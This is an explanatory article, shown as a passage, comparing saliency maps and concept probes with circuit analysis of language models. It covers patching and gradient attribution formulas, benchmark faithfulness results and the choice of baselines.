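# How circuit and feature analysis of language models relates to earlier saliency and concept-probing methods

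## What saliency maps, concept probes and circuit analysis each try to find out

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The coefficients, called weights, come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight and intermediate result, but a large model has billions of these numbers, and none of them are labeled.

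Saliency maps score the parts of an input by their effect on a neural network's output. Concept probes test whether the network's internal state carries a concept people have a name for, such as grammatical number. Circuit analysis traces the internal steps behind a particular behaviour. Researchers developed saliency maps and probes largely before 2020. Circuit analysis began in 2020 with work on an image network and now deals mostly with language models. It reuses many of the older methods' formulas and tests, and researchers disagree about how much of it is new.

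### Image classifiers and language models

An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that some part of a network produces on a given input. Activations change with the input, even though the network's weights stay fixed after training. The network's final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then converts the full set of logits into probabilities.

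The gradient of a logit with respect to an earlier number, such as a pixel's brightness, is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. If the gradient is 2, raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. For larger changes the estimate can be badly wrong, because a network's response is rarely linear. Gradients are popular partly because they take little computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing pixels one at a time takes at least one run of the network per pixel, whereas one forward and one backward pass can give the gradients for all the pixels.

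A convolutional image classifier applies filters to a grid of pixels. A filter is a small grid of weights, five by five for example. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative totals to zero. The result is a new grid that marks where some pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the grids from earlier layers, so edges can combine into curves, and curves into wheels or heads. The last layer gives one logit for each class, such as "Labrador" or "fire engine".

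A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The stream is a running total that every later layer reads and adds its own output to. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. Attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and the rest determine what it copies from them. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and a head can match the two occurrences and bring "Sally" forward. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are small, ordinary neural networks, work on each position separately. At the end,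 the model turns the final state of the residual stream into one logit for every token in its vocabulary, with the highest logits for the likeliest next tokens.

Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them are components of the network. Pixels, image patches and tokens are input parts. Saliency papers often call input parts "features". This can be confusing, because researchers who study circuits use "feature" for a direction in the network's activation space, or a single unit, that they propose is the network's own representation of one property.

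### Three questions about one sentence

A competent language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sentences of this form became a standard test case after Kevin Wang and colleagues analysed them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in 2022. A convenient measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The larger the difference, the more strongly the model favours the correct name.

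Researchers use saliency methods to find out which parts of the input mattered. A saliency method gives each token an attribution score, a number for how much that token contributed to the chosen output. If each word and the comma count as one token, the sentence yields fourteen scores, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. One would expect strong colour on "Mary" and the second "John", and very little on "store". The map would not show why the second "John" matters, which might be because it repeats an earlier name or because it is the subject of "gave".

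Researchers use concept probes to find out what information is present inside the model. Suppose a researcher suspects that the model keeps track of the repeated name. She would collect many sentences of the same form with different names, label each with the name that occurs twice, and record the activations at the last token in some layer. She would then train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the activations. On the example sentence, a successful probe would return "John". She could measure the probe's accuracy over the whole collection and repeat the exercise at each layer to find the depth at which the repeated name becomes readable. Sawant and Krejčí liken probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. The comparison fits both their use and their weakness, because a reading shows that the information is there but not whether the model uses it. The researcher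 also has to think of the concept before she can look for it.

Circuit analysis tries to find which internal parts of the model compute the answer. It would identify a set of attention heads, the connections between them and a role for each: some heads register that "John" occurs twice, and others, with "John" ruled out, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Unlike a heat map, this description predicts the effect of switching off particular heads. If it is right, switching off the heads that register the repetition should shrink the gap between the "Mary" and "John" logits, and switching off heads outside the circuit should make little difference.

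Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make nearly the same distinctions using terms from cognitive science. They compare saliency methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimulus and response alone. They divide research on the inside of networks into semantic interpretation, which concerns what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which concerns the operations it performs on those representations.

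Some methods cross these boundaries. Davies and Khakzar mention class activation mapping, which uses activations inside an image classifier to explain which parts of the input mattered. Researchers can also apply attribution to a model's internals, computing a score for an attention head about as easily as for a token. These scores describe the inside of the model but have the format of a saliency map, which leads to a good deal of confusion about what circuit analysis has established.

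### From saliency maps to circuits

The modern history begins with two papers on image classifiers from the end of 2013. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) presented a way to visualise what the intermediate layers respond to, and used it to find designs that beat the best-known classifier of the day. They also introduced the occlusion method, which covers part of an image with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced what they called an image-specific class saliency map, which uses the gradient of the class score, instead of occlusion, to estimate how much each pixel affects that score. They found the maps good enough to initialise a procedure that separates an object from its background, without training a separate model.

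Research on input parts and research on internal layers began at the same time, but for some years the work on inputs drew more attention. Davies and Khakzar connect this to the tasks of the time. Most networks were classifiers trained on labelled data, and people naturally wanted to know why a classifier had produced a particular output. In those years, "interpretation" and "explanation" usually meant saliency.

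Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear classifier probes in 2016, also for image networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that natural language processing researchers were training similar classifiers at about the same time, to look for linguistic information in the hidden states of language networks. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published concept activation vectors. Their method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from the activations for other inputs. It then takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction in activation space. Language researchers had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Their methods included probes, attention maps and the study of single neurons, and they only occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision.

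*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) introduced circuits and proposed studying a neural network neuron by neuron and weight by weight. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. Its main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that contains families of curve detectors. These units respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each unit in a family responds to a different orientation. The paper's distinctive evidence came from the weights. An early, crude curve detector connects to a later, better one of the same orientation through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights in that grid form a curve. The later unit responds when the earlier one fires at successive points along an arc. Detectors of the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights and suppress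 it. The clearest difference from a saliency map is that this explanation is not tied to a single image.

Chris Olah, the lead writer of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he explains that he wanted to set his work on circuits apart from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted those maps, and shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade people who thought this to take a second look.

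In 2021 the circuits researchers turned from image models to transformers. Their best-known early finding was the induction head, an attention head that works with an earlier head to continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", for example, it helps the model predict "B". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

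Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the strictest, it means finding the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through a model's intermediate representations. More loosely, it means any inspection of a model's internals, any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, or interpretability research as a whole. Olah coined the term to exclude gradient-based attribution, which that community has since adopted as one of its own tools.

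### Three positions on what is new

There are three well-known positions on how the newer work relates to the older. They are about different things (techniques, aims and prospects), so accepting one does not mean rejecting the others.

One view is that research on features and circuits in language models mostly renames older techniques. Saphra and Wiegreffe hold a qualified version of this view. They write that the circuits programme was new and important in computer vision, but that in language, apart from discoveries such as induction heads, it continued an existing field, and newcomers often reinvented that field's methods and rediscovered its findings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports the same complaint from language researchers, along with the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. Methods that score input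 parts, training examples or model components all rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they differ more in perspective than in technique. They conclude that the separate communities should pool their methods.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, Olah describes a different aim, which is to reverse engineer a network as a programmer would a compiled program whose source code is missing. The weights correspond to the program and the activations to its variables. He argues that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by examining its behaviour case by case. In his view, researchers using saliency maps deal with this by studying the neighbourhood of one input at a time. A reverse engineer can hope to learn more, because the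 weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input. Olah thinks reverse engineering a network should be at least as hard as doing the same for a large and complicated computer program.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) expect circuit and feature analysis to fail as earlier methods did. They group saliency maps, visualisations of single neurons and sparse autoencoders as a series of methods that each caused excitement and then disappointed. They suspect that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp can capture a model with terabytes of weights. They conclude that, as a matter of strategy, "we should assume it will not work out". They still want researchers to study the inside of models, but with fewer resources for circuits and more for patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists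 forecast the weather without following every molecule of air.

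## Scoring pixels and scoring internal components with the same formulas

Researchers who score attention heads, neurons and connections in language models mostly use formulas that others first wrote for pixels. Four saliency methods have close counterparts in circuit analysis. Occlusion corresponds to activation patching, and gradient times input corresponds to attribution patching. Integrated gradients corresponds to EAP-IG, and layer-wise relevance propagation corresponds to relevance patching.

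Each method needs an object to score, a baseline to compare it with, and a single number, m, taken from the output. For an image classifier, m is usually the logit of one class. For a language model, it is usually a difference between two logits, such as "Mary" minus "John". A positive score means the object raised m.

### Replacing one part and rerunning the network

Occlusion, the grey-square method, gives a patch of an image the score

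m(original image) − m(image with the patch covered)

If the grey square visits 400 positions, the map costs 400 forward passes, plus one for the untouched image.

Activation patching applies the same subtraction to a component. The researcher first writes a counterfactual input, a second prompt that differs minimally from the original. For the sentence about Mary and John, this could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". She runs the model on this prompt and stores its activations. Then she runs the original prompt, overwrites the activation of one attention head with the stored value, and lets the later layers recompute. The head's score is

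m(original run) − m(original run with the head's counterfactual activation)

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) averages this effect over many prompt pairs. It subtracts in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

The arithmetic is the same as in occlusion, but it is applied to a head instead of pixels, and the baseline is different. Photographs rarely contain grey squares, whereas the head does produce the counterfactual activation on another prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites this as the usual argument for counterfactual inputs, although the choice of baseline is still disputed.

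Patching needs one forward pass per component, on top of the two ordinary runs. That is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but there are far more connections between components. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Patching each one separately would take that many forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

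### Estimating the effect from one gradient

Gradients make it possible to avoid the reruns. If a component has the activation h on the original prompt and h′ on the counterfactual one, the difference between them times the gradient gives the estimate

score ≈ (h − h′) × ∂m/∂h

with the gradient taken at the original input. Where h is a vector, one multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products.

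Gradient times input is this formula with a pixel in place of h and zero in place of h′. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as an improvement on plain gradient maps. Like the plain gradient, it takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, uses the formula with the counterfactual activation as the baseline. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components the model has. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution patching as a rediscovery of gradient times input.

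Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections between components in the same three passes. The residual stream is a running total, so a later component's input has one term for each earlier component. EAP scores the connection from head A to head B by multiplying the change in A's output by the gradient of m with respect to B's input.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, samples the gradient at several points between the baseline and the input. The whole input moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline x′ to its actual value x, and the score of each input part is

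score = (x − x′) × (average of ∂m/∂x along the path)

With enough steps, the scores of all the input parts add up to m at the input minus m at the baseline. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this averaged gradient in the EAP formula. The researcher gradually blends the counterfactual prompt's token vectors into the original's and records the gradients at the model's internal components at each step. Mueller and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-inputs and run it with five steps. A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues, EAP-IG-activations, moves the internal activations along a straight line instead. The computation required is then proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers.

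Applying the formula to components introduced a small error. When the input moves along a straight line, an activation deep inside the network usually does not, so the average gradient times the total change in activation can differ from the change in the output. Suppose h = x² and m = h², and x moves from 0 to 1. The output m rises by 1, but the average gradient of m with respect to h is 2/3, and h changes by 1, so the formula gives 2/3. An older method called conductance multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change in h and adds up the results, which gives 1. Arora and colleagues call the simpler formula "technically mathematically incorrect" but find that the two versions agree closely on language models.

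### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the chosen output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then among the units of the layer before that, and so on down to the pixels. Each unit's score goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 3, and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its total of 6, the inputs receive 2 and 1. The sum of the scores therefore stays roughly constant from layer to layer. The score of any unit has the form

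score = h × ρ

where ρ, the propagation coefficient, combines everything that came back from the later layers. For linear layers, the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input. The methods differ at the non-linear steps, for which LRP has special rules.

Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the activation in this formula with the difference between two prompts:

score = (h − h′) × ρ

This is attribution patching with ρ in place of the gradient, and it also takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Because of the subtraction, the scores no longer have to add up to the model's output.

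In a transformer, most of the special rules treat part of a calculation as a constant during the backward pass. Layer normalisation, for example, divides a vector by its own standard deviation, and RelP holds that divisor fixed. The activation function GELU multiplies a number by a factor that depends on the number itself, and RelP holds that factor fixed. Gated MLP blocks, which some models use, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and RelP gives each quantity half of the credit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also describe a rule that holds attention weights fixed, but they did not apply it in their experiments. RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients do not.

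### Saturation and redundancy

Two small functions show how these methods can disagree. In the first, a component with activation h affects the output through f(h) = min(h, 1), so the output rises with h up to 1 and then stays flat. The actual value of h is 2 and the baseline is 0.

Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the component scores 1. At h = 2 the function is flat and its gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives 2 × 0 = 0 and misses the component. Integrated gradients with four steps can sample the path at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same score as patching. Holding a factor fixed, as RelP does for GELU, also works here. At h = 2 the output is h times 0.5, and treating the 0.5 as a constant gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.

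The second function is f = min(1, h₁ + h₂), where both components have the value 1 and the baseline 0. Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1 because h₂ is still 1, so h₁ scores 0. By the same reasoning, h₂ scores 0. Patching both lowers the output to 0, a joint effect of 1. Integrated gradients moves both components together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each component scores 0.5.

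The first problem is saturation, where the exact patch gives a sensible answer but the single gradient estimates it badly. The second is redundancy, where the single gradient for each component is 0 and matches the effect of the single patch exactly. The error then comes from patching one component at a time, so a better approximation to single patches would not help. Redundancy also occurs in real models, since GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others are switched off.

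Mueller and colleagues describe the integrated-gradients versions of attribution patching as using extra computation to approximate patching more closely. This description fits saturation, but in the redundant case, the score of 0.5 is an equal share of the joint effect, not the effect of patching either one component or both. Arora and colleagues relate integrated gradients to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the components. In the example, whichever component comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.5.

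The path determines how integrated gradients divides the credit. If h₁ moved alone while h₂ stayed at 1, the gradient for h₁ would be 0 along the whole path, and integrated gradients would give 0, as the single patch did. The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. Restoring h₁ alone in the baseline run raises the output from 0 to 1, although removing h₁ from the original run had no effect. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account would need an experiment for every combination of components. With n components, that means 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million when n is 20.

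### How closely the cheap scores match patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and used the difference between the two names' logits as the output. For eight models, they computed the correlation between each method's scores and the exact effects measured by activation patching, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP, rounded to two decimals.

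| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
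| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

For attention outputs, attribution patching is usually close to the exact effect, and in GPT-2 small it is slightly closer than RelP. For MLP outputs it is often poor, and useless in GPT-2 large. Nanda had already reported similar failures. He attributed the failures in the residual stream to its large activations and to layer normalisation, which makes the response far from linear. He also found that linear estimates fail at the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, which acts like an extension of the token embeddings.

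RelP fixes most of this in the smaller models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, its correlations are only between 0.55 and 0.62, so its accuracy on models of that size or larger is uncertain. The comparison also covers only one task and measures accuracy against the results of patching one component at a time, which gives redundant components a score of zero.

A second experiment in the same paper judged circuits differently, by how much of the model's behaviour each one preserved by itself. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M, and the components were features from sparse autoencoders. Circuits chosen with RelP and with integrated gradients did about equally well, although integrated gradients needed ten steps. Roughly 100 features preserved most of the behaviour, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. However, the feature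 circuits also included, as extra components, the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Removing these errors from the residual stream made performance collapse.

### Testing whole circuits on a common benchmark

A high correlation with single patches does not guarantee that the top-scoring components can do the task together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests this directly in its circuit-localization track. A method assigns a score to every component or connection. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring ones as the circuit, sets everything else to its counterfactual activation, and measures the output again. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

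faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the logit difference in the full network, m(C) is the difference when only the circuit runs normally, and m(∅) is the difference when every component has its counterfactual activation. Suppose the right name's logit is 4 higher than the wrong name's in the full network and 4 lower in the fully patched network, so m(N) = 4 and m(∅) = −4. A circuit with m(C) = 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because many models contain components that reduce the logit difference, and a circuit without them can have a larger difference than the full model.

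The benchmark has four tasks: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) dataset, which has an easy and a hard part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task, since GPT-2 small, for example, can hardly do arithmetic.

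The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that nobody has to choose the right size. It plots faithfulness against size and derives two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CPR favours methods that find the components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. CMD favours circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. If the circuits matched the model at every size, CPR would be about 1 and CMD would be 0.

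EAP-IG-inputs did best overall on both measures. Its CMD on indirect object identification ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the four models, while random rankings scored about 0.7. Its lead over plain EAP was often small, though on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.02 against 0.15. In Llama-3.1, plain EAP did better on the colour questions (0.09 against 0.14) and the hard science questions (0.18 against 0.22). Rankings of whole heads and MLP blocks did worse than rankings of connections, probably because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so including one uses much of the budget.

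Exact patching of individual connections had the best CMD on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, much worse than both gradient methods, and it was too slow to run on the larger models. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to use fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that it measures each connection separately, so its scores may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. This is the same redundancy problem as before, although a method that altered many connections together did not score best either.

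Arora and colleagues later ran a wider range of methods on the benchmark's heads and MLP blocks and compared them by CPR. A random ranking scores roughly 0.25. On the validation data, averaged over twelve combinations of task and model, attribution patching scored 0.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.82 with the usual five steps and 1.30 with ten. Exactly patching one component at a time in the original run averaged about 1.15, less than ten-step integrated gradients, although it needed tens of thousands of forward passes per task. When the researchers instead restored single components in the counterfactual run, the rankings were hardly better than random.

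These results also qualify the case for RelP. The version closest to the one Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested averaged 0.85, clearly better than attribution patching but below ten-step integrated gradients. AttnLRP, another adaptation of LRP to transformers, reached 1.32 with a single backward pass per example. It also sends credit back through the attention weights, but splits the credit at each multiplication. How well LRP works therefore depends heavily on the choice of rules. Arora and colleagues also found that the weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the strong ones did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. This fits the correlations with patching, which were also much worse for MLP outputs.

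Most of these methods need a counterfactual prompt for every original prompt, and someone has to design those prompts for each task. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without counterfactual prompts. They paraphrase each prompt several times, compute gradients with respect to the model's weights, and look for directions the gradients share. Heads and MLP weight matrices that contribute heavily to those directions rank highly. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and related methods.

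### Learning the scores

Mask learning finds the scores by training instead of calculating them from a fixed formula. It gives every component a weight between 0 and 1 that blends the component's own activation with the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model keeps its behaviour while using few components. Older versions add a hard-to-tune penalty for large circuits and need a separate training run for each circuit size.

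Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues presented in September 2026, learns a single ranking for all sizes. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller circuit lies inside every larger one. Each component has a score s, which starts at 0. At every training step the algorithm draws a random circuit size k and gives each component the weight

α = σ(s + c)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and c is whatever constant makes the weights add up to k. Each component then produces

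α × (its own computation) + (1 − α) × (its counterfactual activation)

The algorithm measures the logit difference and adjusts all the scores slightly in the direction that increases it. After training, the k components with the highest scores form the circuit of size k.

Arora and colleagues prove that this procedure starts out as a form of integrated gradients. At the first step all the scores are equal, so each of the N components has the same weight, t = k/N. Every component is then the same fraction of the way from its counterfactual activation to its own computation, just as on the path that integrated gradients follows. Let g be a component's gradient times difference at that point. The gradient for its score turns out to be

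t(1 − t) × (g − average of g over all components)

Since k is random, the expected first update averages this expression over the whole path. The result is proportional to integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus the average over all components, apart from an error that shrinks as N grows. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which the authors mostly use, rescales each update, and with some settings only the sign of the gradient matters.

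After the first step the weights start to differ, and the method is no longer equivalent to integrated gradients. The gradients then come from runs in which the more promising components are mostly intact and the others mostly patched, which is the source of the improvement. On heads and MLP blocks, the full method reached an average CPR of 2.06, while a version with the learning switched off averaged 1.33, almost the same as ten-step integrated gradients. The authors also argue that a theorem about the limits of integrated gradients does not apply to their method, because its scores need not add up to the total effect.

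The authors report that the version that ranks connections leads the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that behaved exactly like the full model would score about 1, so the higher average does not mean that this version describes the model better. An average of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, presumably because the method has learned to leave out whatever opposes that answer. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that promote a behaviour, but they are not faithful copies of the model.

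Arora and colleagues criticise the measure themselves. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others. The ten sizes are also unevenly spaced. Half of the area under the curve comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections, and nine tenths comes from those with more than 10%. Small circuits, which are the easiest to study, therefore barely affect the score.

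They therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which records how often the circuit still scores the original answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits much more weight. By this measure the advantage of learning largely disappears. For heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka Attribution averages 0.48 on the validation data and ten-step integrated gradients 0.47. For connections, the standard version averages 0.83, behind EAP-IG-inputs at about 0.93. Sampling small circuits more often during training raises it to between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the optimiser, roughly level with EAP-IG-inputs.

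## The choice of baseline and what an attribution score can prove

An attribution score compares the actual value of an input or activation with a baseline, such as a grey square, a black image or an activation from another prompt. Changing the baseline can change the score's size and even its sign. Suppose a classifier's logit includes twice the brightness of a certain pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the pixel's brightness is 0.25, it scores 0.5 against a black baseline and −0.5 against a mid-grey one. Both scores are correct because they measure the pixel's effect relative to different baselines.

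### Black, average, noisy and blurred images

A black image is a common baseline for integrated gradients. A black pixel matches this baseline, so it always scores 0. In a photograph of a black beetle on a leaf, the nonzero scores would fall on the leaf and the shine of the shell, even if the classifier relied on the dark body.

Using the average colour of the dataset moves the blind spot to pixels of about that colour. Random noise has no fixed blind spot, but every draw gives a different map, so one has to average the maps from many draws. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the large shapes and colours, so the scores cover only edges and texture. A patch of clear sky then scores close to 0 even if its blue colour affects the classification. None of these baselines is neutral, because dark, grey and blurry areas also occur in real photographs and can count for or against a class.

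Covering part of an image with a grey square can also mislead, because photographs rarely contain grey squares and a classifier may respond to the square itself. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that removal always adds some noise. It is therefore hard to know whether the lost pixels or the noise caused a drop in the prediction.

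### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.68% on the ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

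Their test of saliency methods, called ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this finding. A saliency method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel. They then train five new networks from random starting weights on the altered images and average their test accuracy. A method is better if accuracy falls faster as more pixels are replaced. As controls, the researchers also test two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a simple edge filter.

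A small artificial dataset shows why the retraining matters. Each example had 16 numbers, of which only four carried information about the answer. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, which removed the useless numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

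On ImageNet and two collections of bird and food photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass) did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random.

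These results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they first appear because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained networks are not the network that produced the maps. Suppose the original classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A map that highlighted only the watermark would be right about that classifier, but a network retrained on images without the watermark could learn to recognise the horse itself and lose no accuracy.

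ROAR also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing alone brought the ROAR result of a method called InputIBA level with two methods whose maps are naturally smooth. A likely reason is that a network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing block.

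Hooker and colleagues also used a black baseline for integrated gradients but replaced the removed pixels with the average colour. The scores were therefore based on a different comparison from the test, which may have made the method perform worse.

### Four baselines inside a language model

Researchers who score a language model's components mostly choose between zero, an average, noise and a counterfactual input.

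Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. It needs no second prompt, but 0 is not always a neutral value. An attention head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and the later layers will have adapted to it during training. Removing that vector can disrupt those layers in ways unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant part in place. But the average can be a value the model never produces, such as 0 for a head that outputs 3 for one name and −3 for another.

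To make a baseline with noise, the researcher adds large random numbers to the token vectors of the important words, usually at the start of the model, then runs the model and uses the resulting activations as the baseline. A counterfactual input has other real words in place of the important ones.

Suppose the logit difference m rises by 1 whenever a head's output rises by 1. The head outputs 10 on the original prompt, 9 on average over many prompts and 6 on the counterfactual prompt. Its score is 10 with zero ablation, 1 with mean ablation and 4 with the counterfactual baseline. The first score measures everything the head adds to m, the second measures only what is unusual about this prompt, and the third measures what depends on the changed words.

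### Two counterfactuals for one sentence

The choice of counterfactual also matters. For the same original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one counterfactual again changes only the repeated name, so that Mary gives the drink. Another replaces all the names but keeps the pattern: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to".

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, h − h′ is 0 and the component scores 0, even if the model's output depends heavily on it. Researchers can therefore work out in advance which kinds of information they can detect with each counterfactual.

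| Information a component might carry | Repeated name changed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Which two names the first clause contains | Same | Different |
| Whether the first or the second of them is repeated | Different | Same |
| Which name is the right answer | Different | Different |
| That some name is repeated | Same | Same |

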